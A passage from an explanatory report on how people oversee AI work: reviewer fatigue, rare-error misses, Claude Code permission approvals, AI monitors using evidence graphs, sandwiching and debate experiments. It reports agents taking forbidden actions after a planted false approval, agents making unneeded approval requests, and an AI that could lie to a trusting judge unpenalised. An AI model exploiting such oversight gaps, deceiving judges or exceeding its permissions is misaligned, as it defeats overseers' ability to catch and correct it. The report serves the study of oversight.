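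A list of assumptions can show the reviewer choices they didn't know the agent had made. In the second Microsoft study, participants praised the listed assumptions, and some used them to find errors. If an agent notes in one line that it assumed a family lives out of state, a reader who lives in Seattle will object at once. But an agent can list only the assumptions it is aware of, so a short list could mean that it made few assumptions or that it left some out. Two participants in the final study worried that an overview with few or no assumptions was probably incomplete.

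Reviewers also want to know what an agent looked for and did not find. One participant preferred the requirements list because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two displays gave an unjustified impression of confidence. Listing what was not found is probably the easiest way to fix the aquarium mistake, since "youth price not found" takes no more room than an estimate. But such a list covers only what the agent searched for. A participant in the final study said he could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

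Chu's results suggest that when a summary misstates permissions, correcting the summary itself works better than adding a note. He planted a false approval in otherwise sound summaries, and the AI agents reading them took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Replacing the false approval with filler reduced that number to one. Keeping the false approval but adding the true list of permissions at the end reduced it only to 42. People may weigh a correction differently from AI agents, but a reviewer who skims would be wise not to rely on that.

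A better prompt can prevent some false statements. Chu replaced a vague remark in the agents' instructions, that some actions need approval, with a sentence requiring approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent. In an earlier test of the same change, unnecessary requests for approval fell from 278 to 112 of 1,920 attempts, and agents made necessary requests about as often as before. The new wording works only where somebody has written down every requirement. Asking for a summary with a separate section on approvals did not clearly help.

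### Evidence graphs

Most summaries have an AI reword the record, which can present guesses as findings. An evidence graph reorganises the record without changing its wording. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for software work. An ordinary program builds the graph without a language model. It cuts the agent's record into pieces of evidence, each with its original text and location, and groups them into behaviours, so that a user's demand, the agent's action and the response appear together. It then groups related behaviours and links the groups. A reader who wants to know why the agent deleted some files can trace the deletion back to the request that led to it. When the material is a whole codebase, a program also selects the parts that match the task description, so the view can still omit things.

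Sun and colleagues tested whether AI monitors could use the graph to find decisions that a user ought to check. In some cases, they removed requirements from a task description, and the monitor had to notice that the agent had settled those points itself. In others, they replaced a documented behaviour with a different one that passed all the existing tests, such as scoring answers by similarity of meaning when the documentation called for exact matches. The remaining cases came from 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, and the monitor saw only what came before the objection.

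The table shows averages over eight models, calculated from the reported scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Original material | Evidence graph |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the decision, removed requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Locating the evidence, removed requirements | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Finding the decision, real sessions | 0.42 | 0.47 |

With the graph, all eight models got better at locating evidence in the tests with removed requirements. The gains in finding the decision were smaller, and two models each showed no improvement on one of these measures. Organising code as a graph doesn't help by itself, since the monitors usually did worse with an older graph method than when they read the original material.

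A reviewer who read only the monitor's findings would still miss a large share of the decisions worth checking. No group of human reviewers took part in these tests. Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to a coding agent for five real research tasks, which show how people might use it but not whether they catch more errors. The Microsoft studies are a reason to measure this before relying on the graph, because their final interface also made evidence easier to find, yet people caught exactly as many errors as before.

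## How repetition and reliance change the reviewer

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours, but reviewers at work may use the same remedy every day for months. By then they differ somewhat from the people tested, because they have seen thousands of correct answers, formed habits and perhaps stopped practising skills that the AI now supplies.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

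People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first researchers in visual cognition to study it, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, lowering the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate. Untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of the targets when 10 percent or fewer of the items contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

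Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in the session. The cases were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but radiologists may also look more carefully when they know they are taking a test.

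One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of missed cases. Another is habit, since someone who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times may press it again before finishing the search. A reviewer of AI work might similarly skim a page, or click "approve" out of habit.

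Rarity does not always make people miss many more targets. In an experiment in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, people found 48.4 percent of moderately common targets and 43.5 percent of rare ones. Movement made a larger difference, with people finding 51.6 percent of targets in still displays and 40.2 percent in moving ones. If the same holds for text, a person watching an agent's log scroll past will miss more than someone who reads the finished log.

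The rarity of errors becomes more of a problem as AI systems improve. Suppose the share of wrong answers falls from 10 to 1 percent, and as a result the reviewer misses 40 percent of them instead of 20. In 1,000 answers, the number of errors that get through falls from 20 to 4, so the better system is still safer. But the reviewer now catches 6 errors instead of 80, and reads about 167 answers for each error caught instead of 12.5. An organisation that still expects its reviewers to catch 80 percent of errors, as they did when errors were common, will overestimate them, because they now catch 60 percent.

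Experiments on review usually include far more errors than reviewers meet at work. Half of the answers were wrong in the last Microsoft study of a web-browsing agent, and about half of the claims were false in Ought's experiment with film reviews. People would probably catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use. Routing partly offsets this by giving people batches with more errors.

Adding reviewers may not help either, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. When only 10 percent of the images did, students missed 51.1 percent of those images on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. Majority votes of seven missed slightly more,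 since most of the individual votes on those images were wrong. At 25 percent, students missed fewer than half, and voting helped.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. That doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if that many commands were harmless. When Claude presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39 percent of the plans. They may just want something different, but the rejections show that they don't approve everything.

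Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a bad request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

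The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in a low figure, since the same post announces an automatic check that replaces most permission requests. The drop from 17 to 5 percent may overstate fatigue, because testers who click without reading are more likely to reach their fiftieth request. Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, since most testers approved the dangerous command before they had much time to grow tired.

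Many users stop reviewing commands before they run. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have either switched off the permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. According to The Decoder, earlier Anthropic data showed that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 to 9 percent. Experienced users may therefore be replacing step-by-step approval with watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could be a sensible use of their attention, but it requires them to spot rare errors while the agent keeps working.

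In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, ten examples were enough to change people's bids for a tool. A developer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has far more evidence that the next one will be harmless, and is usually right to expect this.

### Twice as many pull requests

Reviewers' habits may also change because they have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per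 reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The table converts these shares into counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
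| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers covered many of these, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

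A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment because it needs none. Some of the shift came from company policy rather than fatigue, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers were also no more lax with AI-written code than with other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge.

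Evidence from other organisations is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI involvement, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors cause it. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent, or to 40 percent in projects that were active throughout. But their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before they had such agents.

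In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, although one would expect the reverse. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, even though all five agents' pull requests merged faster. More comments need not mean more human attention. For example, review bots wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied, so the researchers counted only human comments.

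### What flat merge and revert rates show

He and colleagues found no sign that the extra code was worse. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before (85 percent, down from 91), and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature.

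The merge rate is almost no evidence about the quality of review, because reviewers who approve everything would also keep it high. Reverts are better evidence, since they depend on what happens after the merge. But a fault leads to a revert only if reviewers miss it, somebody notices it later, and that person undoes the change instead of repairing it. The revert rate is therefore

r = d × m × u

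where d is the share of changes that are faulty, m is the share of faulty changes that reviewers miss, and u is the share of missed faults that somebody later finds and undoes.

Suppose 10 percent of changes are faulty, reviewers miss 30 percent of those, and developers later undo a third of the missed ones. The revert rate is 1 percent of all changes. If reviewers start to miss 60 percent and developers undo only a sixth, the revert rate is still 1 percent, but twice as many faulty changes get into the product. These two shifts could easily happen together, because developers who have not read the code are slower to notice its faults.

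A flat rate also fits more reassuring explanations. The AI may write fewer faulty changes, which would make up for weaker review, or human review may never have caught many faults, so that cutting it did little harm. The flat rate does make a sudden collapse unlikely, with faulty code pouring into the product and developers hurrying to remove it. He and colleagues claim no more than that, and they note that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Less reassuringly, with AI use at its April 2026 level, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold and new features only 2.1-fold. Without records of when each bug appeared, He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

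### Raters who outgrow their assistant

Repetition can also make reviewers better. The online raters who checked sentences for Google DeepMind came from the same pool in each round of experiments, so many of them had practised by the last one. Jain and colleagues found that unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on all the sentences. On the 280 where the AI was least confident, it rose from 67.3 percent in the middle round to 74.1 percent in the last.

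Practice is the most likely cause of the improvement, and Jain and colleagues point out that some raters had also done fact-checking for other teams. But the last round had no group of new raters for comparison. The better raters may have been the ones who stayed, and some may have recognised sentences they had seen before.

The search results and quotes that had worked best earlier did not help the better raters. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score, were right on 70.0 percent of the doubtful sentences, compared with 74.1 percent for unaided raters. Without the confidence score, the same display did not significantly reduce accuracy. The table shows overall accuracy when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of raters decided the doubtful ones.

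| What raters saw in the last round | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

The break-even rule for assistants explains why this can happen. As raters improve, they gain less from good advice because they already know more of what it would tell them. They also lose more from bad advice because they have more correct judgements for it to overturn. The AI then has to be right more often to break even, so an unchanged assistant that breaks even with new staff may fall short with the same people a few months later.

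### Skills that reviewers stop using

The raters improved at a task they kept doing themselves, but a reviewer who mostly confirms an AI's verdicts is practising a different task. He and colleagues cite research in which the ability to evaluate, debug and check AI-written code remained concentrated among experienced developers, and access to AI widened the gap between them and others. They also cite a paper on how sustained reliance on AI can erode these skills. If so, relying on an assistant can gradually make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes, because they stop practising the skills they need to catch them.

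A reviewer's unaided accuracy could fall after months with an assistant for reasons other than lost skill. The later cases may be harder, or the reviewer may have more of them to get through. The reviewer may also have come to expect alerts, and so search less thoroughly when none can appear. That habit might disappear after a few days of unaided work, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild. An organisation would need to know the cause before spending money on retraining.

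### Planted errors

An obvious way to help reviewers catch rare errors is to add more errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect. They had people search in pairs, forced them to answer more slowly, and added common targets alongside the rare ones. The only change that helped people find more rare targets was adding a burst of trials with many targets and feedback after each answer among the ordinary trials, which had no feedback. It also increased false alarms.

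Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. The platform mixes in images with known answers and gives people feedback on those. Cancerous cells made up 20 percent of the images that needed labels. People missed fewer of these cells when cancerous cells made up 50 percent of the known-answer images instead of 20 percent. Part of this gain probably came from people being more willing to answer "cancerous", since the researchers describe the result as a better balance between misses and false alarms.

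Two additions helped further. The first was to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, because "30 percent" contains a doubt that "no" hides. The other was to correct the probabilities afterwards, using the known answers to estimate how far people understate the chance of a rare event. The correction has the form

log(q/(1 − q)) = a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b

where p is the stated probability, q is the corrected one, and a and b come from the images with known answers. If a is 1 and b is 1.1, for example, a crowd estimate of 30 percent becomes 56 percent, and an image that the crowd would have passed now counts as cancerous. The correction takes no extra time from the people doing the labelling. It does assume that somebody has a supply of known answers that resemble the real errors, which is difficult when the errors are subtle mistakes by an AI.

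Planting faults in the work takes up reviewers' time. If 1 item in 100 is faulty, adding 10 items with planted faults raises the prevalence to 10 percent and the workload by 10 percent, but people still miss many targets at that rate. Raising the prevalence to 50 percent takes 98 planted faults and almost doubles the work. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted fault ends up in the finished product. The gains are uncertain too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read every image.

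*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, though prevalence affected their search more than reward did. Google DeepMind's bonus may have failed to fix overreliance because it rewarded overall accuracy rather than detection of the AI's mistakes.

### Rotation, deciding first and unaided work

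Rotating reviewers shortens each one's run of approvals, which might help them catch more dangerous commands. Based on Anthropic's figures, testers would have caught about 17 percent of these commands instead of 13.6 percent if every one had come early in a session and all testers had done as well as the early group. Handovers also take time, because the next reviewer has to learn what the agent is doing. Rotation could help more where reviewers start out attentive and then tire, but on this evidence it would leave most dangerous commands approved.

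Jain and colleagues describe overreliance as often rational, because people skip effort that seems unlikely to be worthwhile. Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict removes the option to skip that effort, but it takes time. In the 64-claim report, if reading the advice and reconsidering adds 2 minutes to each careful check, the reviewer gets through 20 claims instead of 24 in 240 minutes.

Each of those 20 claims comes with two separate opinions, so the reviewer can concentrate on the claims where the opinions differ. But a person who has committed to an answer may defend it, as some readers of long stories seem to have done in Xu and colleagues' tests of AI suggestions.

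Periods of unaided work keep reviewers in practice and show what they can still do alone. Based on the time and accuracy that law students gained from the assistant in the Los Angeles court experiment, doing one case in ten without it would have raised their total time by roughly 3.5 percent and the number of wrong decisions by roughly 8 percent. A court might accept this to keep its reviewers in practice, but some of the harm would fall on the people who receive wrong decisions. Taking the unaided cases from files that the court has already decided, and comparing the answers afterwards, would spare those people but add about 13 percent to the reviewers' time instead of 3.5.

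## Measuring whether a remedy helps on balance

A remedy can make reviewers more accurate and still be a bad choice. The extra accuracy may come only from the extra time the remedy takes, or the AI alone may do better than people using it.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares reviewers who use the remedy with reviewers who don't, giving both groups the same time, search engines and other ordinary tools. It also measures how accurate the AI is on its own. Suppose reviewers are right 60 percent of the time unaided and 70 percent with an AI assistant, and the assistant alone is right 75 percent of the time. The assistant has improved the reviewers, but the organisation would have been right more often by accepting all of the assistant's answers. It may still want a person to decide, for legal reasons for example, but it should know that this lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

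Researchers should report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because an organisation needs both figures to apply the break-even rule for assistants to its own work.

The test material should contain several kinds of error. Single sentences and multiple-choice questions can't contain a contradiction between two sections, so a test that uses only those will miss much of the harm that splitting can do. Errors can be planted in sound work, but a planted error may turn out to be harmless. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether AI models would notice realistic flaws inserted into experiment designs from published machine learning papers. To check the flaws, human reviewers compared the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was real and consequential.

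The alternative is to count the errors that human reviewers find in real work, but that count will be too low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge checking automated agents that handled transactions found only about a fifth of the defects that human review found, and two careful people each missed some defects too.

A test should also record how confident reviewers are when they accept faulty work. In the last Microsoft study, the new interface made people more confident in their mistaken approvals, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

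Finally, researchers should repeat the test with the same people after several weeks of use, and have them do some of the work without the remedy. Practice and habit can change how well people perform both with and without it. Google DeepMind's raters, for example, improved until the quotes no longer helped them.

Such tests have to be large. A simulation run before the main experiment in *Confirmation bias* showed that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give a 90 percent chance of detecting an improvement of about eight points, and the Microsoft studies were far smaller than that.

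### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is hard to test because it concerns work that people can't judge, so nobody can tell whether a reviewer accepted the right answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the results. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a more capable model.

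Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022, in a simplified form. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task, MMLU, consists of exam questions up to professional level. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story.

| Accuracy | Exam questions (MMLU) | Stories (QuALITY) |
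|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which uses the same design, measures a method by the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision. In the 2022 experiment, people helped by the model closed 55 percent of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63 percent on the stories. They closed only 40 and 37 percent of the gap between the model's best result alone and the experts. The expert figure for the exam questions is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

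Several choices made the method look better than it might in practice. The researchers excluded one of the five participants on each task because these two people scored 84 and 89 percent without help, which meant they knew too much for a sandwiching experiment. The exclusion suits the design, but it removes people whom the model might not have helped. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The unaided group could not search the web.

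Confidence also rose more than accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence went from 54 to 80 percent, while accuracy went from 57 to 75 percent. When the researchers combined the participants' votes, 84 answers reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, and about 16 of those were wrong.

### Knowledge that the model lacked

*Confirmation bias* used the records of these conversations to look for the source of the improvement. On the exam questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who ended with a wrong one had sent 5.6. The figures were 3.6 and 5.8 in a repeat with a stronger model. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. The paper suggests that many people answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

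Replacing guesses with the model's answers could account for the participants' whole gain. Someone who knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 57 percent, the same as the unaided participants. The model scored 57.2 percent when asked directly. If that person took the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model did equally well on those questions, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6 percent. The participants with the model scored 75.4 percent.

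A person who works this way never judges whether the model is right. The benefit comes entirely from facts that the person knows and the model does not, so it disappears once the model knows them too. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence that conversation would help people oversee a much more capable model.

The message counts don't prove that participants worked this way, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The researchers found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the stories. Nobody had time to read a story, so people rarely knew an answer to begin with. Some reported asking the model for a quotation and then finding it in the text, which is a real check. Quotations were also the most effective help in an early round of Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments.

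### Two experiments on trusting the AI

The same researchers then ran two experiments with questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. They chose these subjects so that participants would know very little that the AI did not. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75 percent of the questions correctly.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to GPT-3.5 about them and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by copying the AI's answers. According to the counts in *Confirmation bias*, the AI was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and people got 72 of those 192 right. But on the 576 questions the AI got right, they got about 100 wrong. The figure of 72 overstates their skill, because in 20 of those cases the AI had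 switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people usually made the AI contradict itself or combined its answers to different questions. These methods may stop working with models that make consistent mistakes.

Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, though this comparison was not one of the planned tests. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, and the planned tests showed no benefit.

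The main experiment gave people much more time. Its 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the answer was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

| Group | Average accuracy |
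|---|---|
| AI answer and online research | 74% |
| AI answer, suggested questions and online research | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| AI answer alone | 75% |

The 106 people spent a total of roughly 1,700 hours on research and did no better than someone who copied the AI's answers. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Participants often wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. But a non-specialist who doesn't know where to look will often find nothing, whether or not the AI is right.

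The suggested questions were of little use. Experts thought that only 39 percent of the questions suggested alongside wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave, participants with the suggestions did slightly worse than those without. In the second, where participants earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer, the difference disappeared.

The group without AI had only ten members, and the researchers did not choose them at random. But two of them scored 87.5 and 89.6 percent, more than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answer, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent. Seeing the AI's answer may move reviewers' scores towards the middle, helping the weakest reviewers and holding back the best. An organisation could easily test this by letting its best reviewers work without the AI for a while.

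The researchers recommend comparing any new procedure with having the AI argue for the answer it believes. They knew of no published test in which people judging a leading model did better with an oversight method than with this simple procedure. Their own methods were also simple, so the result is weak evidence about full debates with several rounds.

### When people and AI beat the better of the two

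*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made the same comparison by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the same measure as in the Microsoft studies. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

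The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One earlier study found both patterns using the same design and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task. People recognised 81 percent of birds without the AI and 90 percent with it. Their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55 percent without the AI and 69 percent with it, still below the AI's 73 percent.

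Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This is a problem for scalable oversight, which deals with tasks that AI does better than people. Human-AI combinations also did worse on decisions between fixed options than on creative tasks (−0.27 against 0.19), and accepting or rejecting a piece of work is a decision of this kind. However, comparing the combination with the better of the human or the AI alone is a little harsh, because the higher score in a small experiment is partly luck, and an organisation choosing in advance would not always pick the better option.

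The update, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. In these studies, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results measured the AI alone, so more than 90 percent can't be used to tell whether the person improved on what the AI could do. People and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, which offers some support for splitting and routing. But this finding was exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

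The average is a poor guide to any one remedy, because results vary far more between these experiments than chance would explain. The data also don't cover lasting effects on learning or skill. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Experienced reviewers may therefore do better than the people in these experiments, though experienced reviewers also form habits. In the 2026 update, humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, and the second AI that did the larger checks might miss the same errors as the first.

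### Rewarding honest answers

When a procedure is used to train an AI, the judge's accuracy can be the wrong thing to measure. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, so is the judge. But the judge checks nothing, so the AI could start lying without being penalized.

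They propose the agent score difference, which compares what the AI would earn by arguing for the true answer with what it would earn by arguing for the false one:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that one. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so the AI does slightly better by being honest. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

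Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several procedures on 100 school mathematics problems, with the small model GPT-4o mini as judge. Their version of the score is twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it runs from −2 to 2. The judge scored 1.24 with no help, 1.23 after reading one argument from one AI, and between 1.37 and 1.42 with debate. When the judge could question a single AI, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, probably because the AI persuaded the judge to agree with it.

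Debate scored highest, but less than 0.2 above no help at all. The test relies on models that argue for a false answer because the researchers told them to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue more convincingly. Because the score is an average, it could also hide a rare lie that does great damage.

### The 64-claim report, remedy by remedy

To compare the remedies, suppose each gets 240 minutes on the 64-claim report, which contains a wrong figure, a mistake only a specialist would see, and a contradiction between two claims. The chance of catching an error is the share of the report covered multiplied by the chance of seeing the error once it is covered. The next table lists the assumptions.

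| Procedure | What the reviewer covers | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 24 random claims at 10 minutes each (37.5%) | Always the wrong figure, never the specialist mistake, the contradiction half the time if both claims are covered |
| Splitting | 60 of the 85 checks at 4 minutes each (71%) | The wrong figure 80% of the time, never the specialist mistake, the contradiction 80% of the time but only if one check includes both claims |
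| Debate | Up to 15 disputes at 15 minutes each, 12 of them false alarms; the attacker finds each error 70% of the time | Always the wrong figure and the contradiction, the specialist mistake a quarter of the time |
| AI assistant | 24 random claims with an AI verdict that is right 85% of the time | As with no remedy, but the reviewer adopts the AI's verdict on single claims 70% of the time |
| AI checks first | The 24 claims the AI doubts most; the wrong figure is among them 80% of the time | As with no remedy |
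| Summary | 16 claims chosen without regard to errors (25%), after which the reviewer stops | As with no remedy |

The 70 percent for debate is close to the 72 percent of known bugs that the best code-reviewing agent found in its test. The 80 percent for checking first is based on the AUROC of 0.81 from the section on routing. Most of the other figures are guesses, including the four minutes per check, which rests on the assumption that splitting makes each claim easier to judge.

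The first three columns of results show the chance of catching each error. The fourth is their sum, which is the average number of errors caught. The last shows how that sum changes if the AI notices only one error in five.

| Procedure | Wrong figure | Specialist mistake | Contradiction | Errors caught, of three | If the AI notices one error in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38% | 0% | 7% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
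| Splitting | 56% | 0% | 3% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Debate | 70% | 18% | 70% | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| AI assistant | 34% | 22% | 7% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| AI checks first | 80% | 0% | 7% | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Summary | 25% | 0% | 3% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If the attacker is good at finding errors, debate ranks first by a wide margin, followed by prioritizing which claims to check. If the AI notices only one error in five, debate is no better than the reviewer working alone. Prioritizing claims and using the assistant are then worse than working alone, because the reviewer spends time on the wrong claims or accepts false reassurance. Splitting the work into pieces ranks first in that case because it doesn't depend on the AI, provided that people choose and check the pieces.

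A catch rate of one in five is realistic, since the AI judge in *Catching One in Five* did about that well. A checker whose errors correlate strongly with those of the AI that wrote the report could also have that rate. Under these assumptions, debate beats splitting only if the attacker finds more than about 26 percent of the errors.

Other assumptions change the ranking less. If a split check takes more than about six minutes instead of four, splitting is worse than no remedy at finding the wrong figure. If 5 percent of split checks raise false alarms that each take ten minutes to settle, the chance of finding the wrong figure falls from 56 to 50 percent. The low chance of catching the contradiction assumes that several people share the checks. One person who did all 60 and remembered claims as well as the unaided reviewer would catch it about 25 percent of the time.

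The totals also treat the three errors as equally harmful. If the specialist mistake is the one that could hurt somebody, only debate and the assistant have any chance of catching it, and each does so less than a quarter of the time. A specialist who spent ten minutes on the right claim would do better than any of these procedures, but somebody would have to know which claim to check.

The most important figure here is the share of the AI author's real errors that the AI checker notices. An organisation can estimate it from a collection of those errors, including some that came to light only later. Planted errors are easier to collect but may overstate how well the checker performs.
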